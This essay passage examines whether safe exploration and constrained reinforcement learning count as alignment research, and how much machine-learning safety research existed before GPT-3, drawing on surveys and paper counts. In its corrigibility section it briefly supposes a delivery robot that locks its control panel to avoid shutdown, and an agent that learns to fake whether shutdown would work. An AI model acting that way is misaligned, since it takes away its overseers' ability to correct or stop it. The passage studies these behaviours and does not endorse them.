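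His reservation was that avoiding literally every mistake would be prohibitively hard, because it would require either a formal definition of a mistake or an overseer who can spot one before it happens. People don't meet that standard either. He preferred the smaller target of preventing catastrophic mistakes and making sure that a system is always trying to do what people want. This is a convincing argument against perfect safe exploration, but most of the research already had a smaller target, as with the island, where there is exactly one thing to avoid.

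The *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* puts both safe RL and, a few paragraphs later, intent alignment (alignment in the narrow sense) under robustness. Christiano had separated this narrow sense from questions of competence, but Shah put the two side by side. The grouping supports only weak conclusions, because Shah warned readers that AI safety work is hard to cluster and that he had spent more effort on the prose than on the hierarchy.

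His selection rules matter more. He mostly left out papers whose main result was an improvement on some metric, since there is little to say about them in a yearly review beyond reporting the improvement, though he called them obviously important. A typical paper on a constrained RL algorithm reports this kind of result, either higher reward at the same cost or lower cost at the same reward. The small amount of constrained RL in the review is therefore better explained by the review's format than by where he drew the boundary of alignment.

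Not everyone who followed the field wanted it to move closer to machine learning. The *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* comparison, an annual guide for donors, called MIRI's 2016 announcement that it would partly shift towards the machine-learning literature a mistake, but conceded that MIRI's published research had changed less than the announcement suggested. Amodei and colleagues had recommended safe exploration partly because an ordinary machine-learning researcher could start on it straight away, a reason that would carry little weight with readers who shared the guide's view.

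### Objections to separating safety from design

Some researchers rejected the choice between safety and capability. Pushmeet Kohli, who led a research team at DeepMind, compared AI to a bridge in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The engineers who design a bridge don't leave it to a separate team to make sure it stays up. In Kohli's view, making AI systems robust and reliable is likewise a central part of designing them.

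If Kohli is right, Hubinger's remark that avoiding accidental mistakes is "just a capabilities problem" is about who should do the work, and is no reason to think it isn't safety work. But the bridge comparison covers only half of the subject, because everyone building a bridge agrees on where it should go. A specification problem is more like a sound bridge built in the wrong place, and the engineers responsible for keeping it standing won't notice the mistake.

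Ray and colleagues described the relationship between constrained RL and alignment research in two different ways within one paper. When they reviewed earlier definitions of safety, they listed the 2008 paper on fatal transitions alongside work on reward learning and debate. They described the reward learning and debate work as based on the view that an agent is safe if it acts, reasons and generalises in line with human preferences. This makes alignment research one of several approaches to defining safety. When they answered their critics, they presented the same work on reward learning and debate as the mainstream attempt to solve the alignment problem, and described constraints as compatible with it and complementary to it. Constrained RL is then a separate field that helps alignment research. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they could support different conclusions about how to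 classify Safety Gym.

Classifications published after GPT-3 still kept reliability inside AI safety. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described AI safety as technical work to ensure that systems operate safely and reliably, and divided its problems into robustness, assurance and specification. Hendrycks's Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Safety* (2022), began with research on making systems perform reliably. Neither source shows what people thought before GPT-3, but both count against the suspicion that researchers in the early years put reliability under safety only because they had little else to put there. Both use the word "safety", though, so someone who doubts that safe exploration is alignment can agree with them.

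### Four inclusion rules

The surveys are consistent with at least four rules for what counts as alignment research. Under the loosest, any work on making machine learning safe counts. Under a second, work counts if the people doing it took it up because of risks from advanced AI. Under a third, work counts if it addresses a failure one would expect of highly capable systems, regardless of who did it or why. Under the strictest, only work on alignment in the narrow sense counts.

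Ten works from before 28 May 2020, the date of the GPT-3 paper, are enough to show how the rules differ. Five are about safe exploration or constrained RL. Four are familiar: the turbine paper by Hans and colleagues, Constrained Policy Optimization, the work on blocking catastrophes in Atari games, and Safety Gym. The fifth is delegative reinforcement learning, which Vanessa Kosoy of MIRI published in 2019. In her scheme, a person steps in to keep the agent from taking irreversibly bad actions, and she proved a limit on how far the agent then falls short of the best possible result.

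Three more works are about learning from human judgement: the method of rating video clips by Christiano and colleagues (2017), the work by Reddy and colleagues on hypothetical behaviour, and debate, by Irving and colleagues (2018). In debate, an AI system trains by arguing against a copy of itself in front of a human judge. Irving and colleagues hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than telling one, so that honesty would be the winning strategy.

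The last two are sets of test environments, the gridworlds and SafeLife. Wainwright and Eckersley released SafeLife through the Partnership on AI in *Introducing SafeLife* (2019). SafeLife tests for side effects by giving an agent a great deal of power to change its surroundings and checking whether the agent changes more than the task requires.

| Work | Safe machine learning | Motive | Forecast | Narrow alignment |
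|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hans and colleagues, turbine (2008) | Yes | No | Disputed | No |
| Achiam and colleagues, CPO (2017) | Yes | Unclear | Disputed | No |
| Saunders and colleagues, Atari (2017) | Yes | Probably | Disputed | No |
| Kosoy, delegative RL (2019) | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Ray and colleagues, Safety Gym (2019) | Yes | Unclear | Disputed | No |
| Leike and colleagues, gridworlds (2017) | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |
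| Wainwright and Eckersley, SafeLife (2019) | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Arguably |
| Christiano and colleagues, video clips (2017) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Irving and colleagues, debate (2018) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reddy and colleagues, hypothetical behaviour (2019) | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |

If only the clear yeses count, the four rules admit ten, four, five and three works respectively. If the doubtful cases count too, they admit ten, nine, ten and five. The selection deliberately mixes kinds of work, so these totals can't be used to estimate proportions in the field. They show that uncertainty about how to apply a rule can affect the number of works admitted as much as the choice of rule.

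The work on human judgement is classified almost the same way under all four rules. The five works on safe exploration and constrained RL all count as alignment research under the loosest rule, and none do under the strictest. The two rules in between give quite different results for these five.

### How the entries change status

Judging by motive divides the five by who wrote them. Kosoy's work counts as alignment research and the turbine paper by Hans and colleagues doesn't, although both address much the same danger. Hans and colleagues relied on a cautious backup policy, and Kosoy relied on a human adviser. The two works were written eleven years apart and for different reasons, but an engineer who needed the technique would read both.

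Motives are also hard to establish. The paper by Ray and colleagues opens with robots that might injure people, power grids, medical question-answering and recommender systems that might show users extremist content. It brings up AGI when answering critics of constrained RL. Dario Amodei, one of its three authors, had led the 2016 list of accident problems, which makes a concern with advanced AI likely but doesn't establish why this project went ahead. Motive matters in a history of the people who worried about advanced AI, but it is a poor way to classify research, since two identical papers could be classified differently if they were written for different reasons.

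All five get the same classification under the forecast rule, because they all concern an agent that does harm before it has learned what to avoid. Everitt and colleagues expected AGI to face this problem. Shah doubted that it mattered much in the long run. The theorem by Cohen and colleagues about agents that try everything would have been relevant here, but came out in June 2020, just after the cutoff.

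The case for including all five seems stronger, because intelligence can't make up for missing evidence, as in the choice between two untried actions that Plaut and colleagues described. Shah's comment doesn't contradict this, because he was ranking worries and did not predict that this one would go away. Oddly, a 2008 paper about gas turbines then counts under the rule as research on a failure of highly capable systems. Anyone who finds that absurd is probably applying the motive rule instead.

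The test environments are borderline under the narrow rule. Four of the eight gridworld problems are specification problems, but the island environment is not one of them. SafeLife has a good claim to inclusion because an agent that damages its surroundings while pursuing a goal is following an incomplete statement of what people want. Everitt and colleagues put side effects under value specification for that reason. But if the agent failed to foresee the damage, the problem is closer to a lack of skill.

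Whether the narrow rule excludes constrained RL depends on what the constraint is about. In the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, Shah discussed corrigibility, roughly an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, and noted that constrained optimisation could achieve a version of it. Until somebody presses the shutdown button, the agent pursues its task but must remain able to shut down. After that, it works on shutting down. The agent's task before the button is pressed is a constrained RL problem with a cost limit of zero and a cost of 1 for every step on which people would be unable to shut it down. A delivery robot that locked its control panel to finish faster would earn more reward but break the constraint.

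In principle, CPO or a Lagrangian method could train an agent on this cost with the same code that keeps a simulated car out of painted circles. A paper that did this would be about whether people stay in control of a system, and most people who use the narrow definition would want to count it as alignment research. Shah pointed out that MIRI had a stricter idea of corrigibility, which was meant to come from a simple change to the agent's values rather than from a constraint on a powerful system. Researchers would also have to measure whether a shutdown would work, which a capable agent might learn to fake. Still, the exclusions in the last column of the table apply to particular papers and the costs used in them, not to constrained RL as a method.

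## Whether it shows substantial machine-learning safety research before GPT-3

After language models became popular, critics argued that early writers on AI risk had prepared for a kind of machine nobody built. Those writers had imagined an agent that pursues a badly worded goal literally, which doesn't much resemble a chatbot that understands what its user means. People at MIRI have conceded that they didn't expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 so early, though they say their arguments never depended on AI being bad at it. Another possible defence is that safety research using machine-learning methods was already substantial by May 2020, with safe exploration as an obvious example.

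### Three historical claims

This defence conflates three claims that need different evidence. The existence claim is that a lot of machine-learning safety research appeared before GPT-3, whoever wrote it. The centrality claim is that prosaic alignment, which works with roughly current methods, was a main activity of the people who worried about advanced AI. The anticipation claim is that those people expected powerful AI to come from systems trained to imitate human text.

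Each of these claims can be true even if the next is false. Suppose engineers with no interest in AI risk write 1,000 papers on safe robots, while the AI-risk community writes 90 theoretical essays and 10 machine-learning papers. Then the existence claim is true but the centrality claim is false. If the whole AI-risk community had spent 2019 training robot arms, the centrality claim would be true, but the anticipation claim could still be false.

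Safe exploration papers directly support the existence claim under the loosest of the four inclusion rules, since each one adds to the total. They bear on the centrality claim only if people worried about advanced AI wrote or promoted them, as with the gridworlds paper, and then only as a share of those people's work. They are almost no evidence for the anticipation claim, because building a simulated car that avoids painted circles doesn't show whether a researcher expected GPT-3.

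### Participants' accounts

David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on reward modelling, writes in his series of posts *Diary of a Doomer* that AI safety was still establishing itself as a legitimate research area within machine learning when he started his doctorate. In a later post, he writes that "pragmatic" safety research, meaning work rooted in current approaches to AI, gained ground slowly and steadily for a few years and then surged in popularity from 2020. He attributes the surge to language models, which made the problems obvious and the solutions commercially valuable.

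His account supports a modest version of the existence claim, that some safety research existed before GPT-3 but most of the growth came later. It is also a reason to distrust any total that combines the years before and after 2020.

*What just happened?*, an essay by someone who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, is more helpful on how central this research was. It describes a "partial paradigm shift" towards empirical work that began around the time OpenAI was founded. The 2016 list of accident problems was an early step, and Christiano's writings on prosaic AI supplied the main arguments. The essay's author calls the shift "partial" because, in their view, Christiano never worked out a defensible research strategy, and not as an estimate of how many people changed their approach.

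The research programme in the essay centres on scalable oversight, so that shift was not mainly about safe exploration. Three proposals for scalable oversight were circulating around 2018: debate, recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification. Iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal, would combine many learners that imitate humans into a more capable system, in the hope that the whole stays as safe as its parts. Alignment researchers discussed it far more than the other two.

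*What just happened?* also quotes a much less flattering assessment from the first paper by Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded after GPT-3. According to that paper, most alignment research dealt with "very specialized systems", tested one technique on part of the problem, or was speculative and theoretical. Safety Gym's robots are specialised systems. Anthropic's researchers accepted that the earlier research existed but denied that it tackled the whole problem. They called this understandable, since there had been no capable general-purpose systems to study. They were also introducing their own approach, and people tend to be least generous about earlier work when they do that.

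Descriptions of the field after GPT-3 may not apply to the period before it. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an essay about a language model that rates stories for violence, calls prosaic alignment the most popular paradigm in modern alignment research. That popularity may be a result of language models, in which case the essay's claim is not evidence about the field in 2019.

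Neither Krueger nor *What just happened?* makes the historical claim as stated above. A careful defender could put it like this. By May 2020, people who worried about advanced AI had spent about four years on machine-learning safety experiments at two of the leading laboratories, and had published lists of problems, test environments and methods. One of those methods, learning from human preferences, later became a common way to train chatbots. All of this could be true even if nobody had foreseen GPT-3.

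### Published counts of safety papers

How much research amounts to "substantial" is partly a matter of counting, and the available counts differ enormously because they admit different papers.

The narrowest definition of safety research comes from *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which Riedel and Deibel released in December 2020 to help donors assess organisations. TAI stands for transformative AI, roughly AI powerful enough to change society as a whole. They included a paper only if concern about such AI had motivated it, and excluded any that its authors would probably have written anyway. This is close to the rule that classifies work by motive. It excludes most research on self-driving cars and on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model.

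Riedel and Deibel found 92 technical papers for 2019, the last full year before GPT-3, including 73 from 17 organisations with a declared interest in the safety of transformative AI. That is fewer than two papers a week, so one diligent reader could have kept up with them. The figure is probably a little low, because Riedel and Deibel aimed for near-complete coverage only of those 17 organisations. They also date papers by formal publication, which moves some early work past the cutoff. One paper available since at least 2017 is listed under 2020. Their 2020 figure of 82 can't be split at the end of May, when GPT-3 was released, so it doesn't show how many papers came before the cutoff.

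The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project within CSET, is at the other extreme. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research as work focused on ensuring that AI systems do what their makers intend, with minimal adverse side effects, in real-world conditions. That covers explainability, bias and a good deal of human-computer interaction. CSET staff labelled articles by this definition, and ETO trained a classifier on their labels. Using this classifier, *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 safety articles for 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. The update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counts about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023 and warns that the classifier sometimes includes articles that don't belong.

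Both periods run well past GPT-3. The only annual figures come second-hand, from DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024), which reports that safety papers rose from around 1,800 a year to over 7,000 between 2017 and 2022. If the annual number never fell below 1,800, at least 5,400 papers appeared from 2017 to 2019. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports from the same data that 5% of the 172,621 AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021 were about safety. That is roughly 8,600 papers, an unknown share of which appeared after GPT-3.

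ETO's definition is broad, but it may not include safe exploration. ETO doesn't name it among the topics that ordinarily count, although "monitoring and control" might cover some of it. Papers that rely on benchmark gains to show their value are less likely to count, and a typical paper on a constrained RL algorithm does this. The definition also concerns deployed systems, whereas safe exploration is often about harm during training. The rules ordinarily exclude research agendas, so they would exclude the 2016 list of accident problems.

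For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used CSET's map of scientific literature, which groups papers into clusters by who cites whom. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a safety keyword and at least half were about AI. They kept 13 after reading titles, and after sampling abstracts they kept the eight in which at least 40% of papers seemed relevant.

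Those eight clusters contain 15,197 papers: 6,154 on robustness, 5,004 on interpretability and 4,039 on reward learning. Not all of them are about safety. Applying Toner and Acharya's estimates of each cluster's relevance reduces the total to about 12,700, or about 12,400 with the figures in their appendix, which differ for two clusters.

Toner and Acharya used "safe exploration" as a search term, but they don't describe any of their 13 shortlisted clusters as being about it. This is probably because papers on safe exploration mostly cite other work on reinforcement learning, so a method based on citations groups them with that work. Toner and Acharya mention this possibility for some papers on reward learning. Their total may therefore leave out most research on safe exploration.

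Much of the machine-learning safety research before GPT-3 was about adversarial examples, such as pictures that a model misclassifies because someone has changed a few pixels. The largest cluster in their total, with 4,406 papers, is almost entirely about them. The robustness clusters had almost no papers before 2014, grew slowly from about 2015, and grew quickly from around 2017 to 2020. This is good evidence that substantial machine-learning safety research existed before GPT-3, under a loose rule for what counts, but it has little to do with safe exploration.

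Another possible source is the Alignment Newsletter's spreadsheet of every item it has summarised. The newsletter's issues link to the spreadsheet but don't give totals. The entries also mix alignment research with other work, because each issue has a section on other progress in AI. One issue puts a robot that learns to move like an animal in that section and a Minecraft competition under learning human intent. The spreadsheet also wouldn't be an independent check on Riedel and Deibel's database, since they list the newsletter among their sources.

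### Totals with and without safe exploration

| Source | What it counts | Period | Papers | Without safe exploration and constrained RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riedel and Deibel | Technical work motivated by transformative AI | 2019 | 92 | Not separated |
| Toner and Acharya | Eight clusters of papers that cite each other | Up to the map's update in August 2021 | 15,197 | Not separated |
| ETO | Anything close to AI safety, in English | 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | Not separated |
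| ETO | The same | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | Not separated |

As the last column shows, none of these sources reports safe exploration or constrained RL separately for the years before June 2020, so nobody can subtract them from the published totals. Riedel and Deibel divide papers only into technical work and work on matters such as governance and forecasting, though they hoped to add finer categories. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* (2025) has a heading for safe reinforcement learning and control, whose examples include constrained Markov decision processes and safe exploration. To get separate counts, someone would have to apply that heading to the older papers.

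A rougher test is to remove all three robustness clusters, since Toner and Acharya filed "safe exploration" under robustness. That leaves 9,043 papers, or about 60% of the total. The test removes thousands of papers that have nothing to do with safe exploration, and it may miss a few safe-exploration papers in the robot-learning clusters. Most of the total lies outside the category where Toner and Acharya expected to find the subject. Because the data run past GPT-3, the test doesn't establish this for May 2020.

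It is unknown how many of the 92 papers counted for 2019 were about safe exploration or constrained RL, but changing the definition of safety research has a much larger effect than removing them would. Around 1,800 papers from 2017 met ETO's definition, nearly 20 times as many as met Riedel and Deibel's for 2019. Excluding safe exploration and constrained RL would make as much difference only if they accounted for 95% of the papers. The argument about motive therefore matters more than the one about safe exploration for judging whether safety research was substantial before GPT-3.

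The early counts are also hard to compare with later ones. According to *What just happened?*, the standard for calling something alignment research fell dramatically over the following years, until companies were presenting work on making chatbots more useful as alignment. If that is right, part of the growth since 2020 comes from a looser use of the word, which makes the early literature look smaller by comparison than it was. The essay is partisan, because it argues throughout that alignment researchers sped up the development of AI. But its examples are specific. One is a project to let a language model browse the web, which the project's lead justified partly by arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest.

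### Robots, games and human text

Most research on safe exploration was about robots and game agents, which critics of the early community can hold against it. But that focus is what one would expect from people who thought powerful AI would come from agents that act in a world. *What just happened?* reports from memory that the only language work at DeepMind around 2018 and 2019 involved training virtual characters to follow instructions in game-like environments. Another team there was building a huge virtual world called Gaia, in which agents would hunt and eat each other, in the hope that they would become intelligent. If powerful AI had come from a project like Gaia, safe exploration would have mattered a good deal.

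Still, a researcher's test environment is weak evidence of what that researcher expects. People studied game agents in 2017 because they were available and cheap to run. Learning from human preferences also began with simple behaviours in toy environments before researchers at OpenAI applied it to language models, and nobody now concludes that the method was only about games. Similarly, Dai and colleagues used constrained RL in 2023 to train a language model to be both helpful and harmless. This shows that the mathematics was useful for language, but not that anyone had designed it for that purpose.

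In 2019 Ray and colleagues did mention a language task, medical question-answering, which people now use chatbots for every day. But it appears in a list of plausible applications of RL, next to power grids, and all the environments in Safety Gym contain robots. The passage is evidence that they thought about AI systems that talk, but it leaves open whether those systems would learn by imitating human text.

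Better evidence for the anticipation claim comes from elsewhere and concerns only a few people. According to *What just happened?*, Dario Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values. Around 2018 he had written a long, unreleased document on the idea that enough computing power would be the main ingredient of advanced AI. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on debate, argued in a paper at OpenAI that language alone might be enough, because people have already put their knowledge of the world into it. Iterated amplification starts from systems that imitate humans, although not necessarily their writing.

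These people were not typical. The essay's author recalls that when Jan Leike told DeepMind's safety team in 2019, on similar grounds, that AGI might be about six years away, almost nobody there except the co-founder Shane Legg was sympathetic. OpenAI also had GPT-2 by that year, so taking an interest in language models required less foresight than it would have in 2016.

The older arguments had a different focus. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a scholarly history of the field, identifies the intelligence explosion as a recurring idea. This is I. J. Good's suggestion that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines. *How hard a problem is alignment?*, a more recent essay, reports that its author has become more optimistic over the past half-decade, mainly because of the properties of language models, and explains why certain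 earlier concerns don't apply to them. If so, those concerns were about a different kind of system, which counts against the anticipation claim but doesn't affect the other two.

### The research that remains

The case for centrality still has support if safe exploration is left out. Ray and colleagues counted five other approaches as mainstream alignment research: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (2016), in which an agent infers what a person wants while working with them; learning from preferences (2017); and iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling (all 2018). They also included two methods for limiting an agent's side effects. All of this work predates GPT-3, and none of it is constrained RL. The list is persuasive because Ray and colleagues wanted to promote constraints, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the standing of the alternatives.

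These approaches also fit the centrality claim better than safe exploration does, because most came from people who were openly concerned about advanced AI and discussed the approaches at length with one another. MIRI is still hard to fit with the claim, because much of its work was on the theory of agents. Anyone who argues that prosaic alignment was central by 2020 has to treat MIRI as one school among several, which is defensible for 2019 but much less so for 2014.

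However, large paper counts for this remaining work deserve some suspicion. Toner and Acharya thought reward learning fitted awkwardly under AI safety. Much of the work in their three clusters seemed to aim at making robots more responsive to individual users, and the most cited papers dated from 2000, 2004 and 2009. The 4,039 papers in those clusters are no better a measure of the AI-risk community than a count of constrained RL papers would be. If Hans and colleagues' gas turbine work is excluded because of its motive, most of this robotics work should be excluded for the same reason.

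### Influence and staffing

Riedel and Deibel warn that the drawbacks of measuring research by papers or citations are "massive", and the early history supports this. In any total of papers, the 2017 paper on learning from video clips counts the same as one that nobody used. Yet according to *What just happened?*, the work that began with such experiments led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions, and contributed to ChatGPT.

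Citations are a somewhat better measure, but a work may be cited for something other than safety. While looking for safety research, Toner and Acharya found a cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI. Its most cited work by far was Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near*, and the 2016 list of accident problems came second. Fourth was a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which people probably cite for the observation that walking is harder for machines than chess. Outside that cluster, one paper on adversarial examples had more than 6,000 citations. Adversarial examples clearly influenced machine learning more than AI-risk arguments did at that time, which supports the existence claim but not the centrality claim.

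Staffing would be the most natural measure of what a community was doing, but papers are a misleading guide to that too. MIRI had stopped publishing its research by default, so its staff barely appear in the database, and most of the few papers listed for it in 2020 had already been public for years. A university robotics group that published ten papers a year on constrained RL would rank above MIRI in any count based on papers without adding anyone to the AI-risk community.

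The available staffing figures date from after GPT-3. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* repeats an estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers, against perhaps 100,000 or more people working on machine learning. It puts OpenAI's scalable alignment team at about seven people in a company of around 400. If the field was that small after the surge Krueger describes, it was presumably smaller in 2019. These numbers limit how substantial the research could have been, but they don't show whether it was central, because a small field can still be the main occupation of the people in it.

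*How hard a problem is alignment?* counts person-years of effort to compare AI safety with the steam engine and the Apollo programme. Person-years worked before May 2020 would be a better measure for the centrality claim than a count of papers. But whoever did the counting would have to decide whether to include the four years a doctoral student spent teaching a simulated robot not to hit vases.
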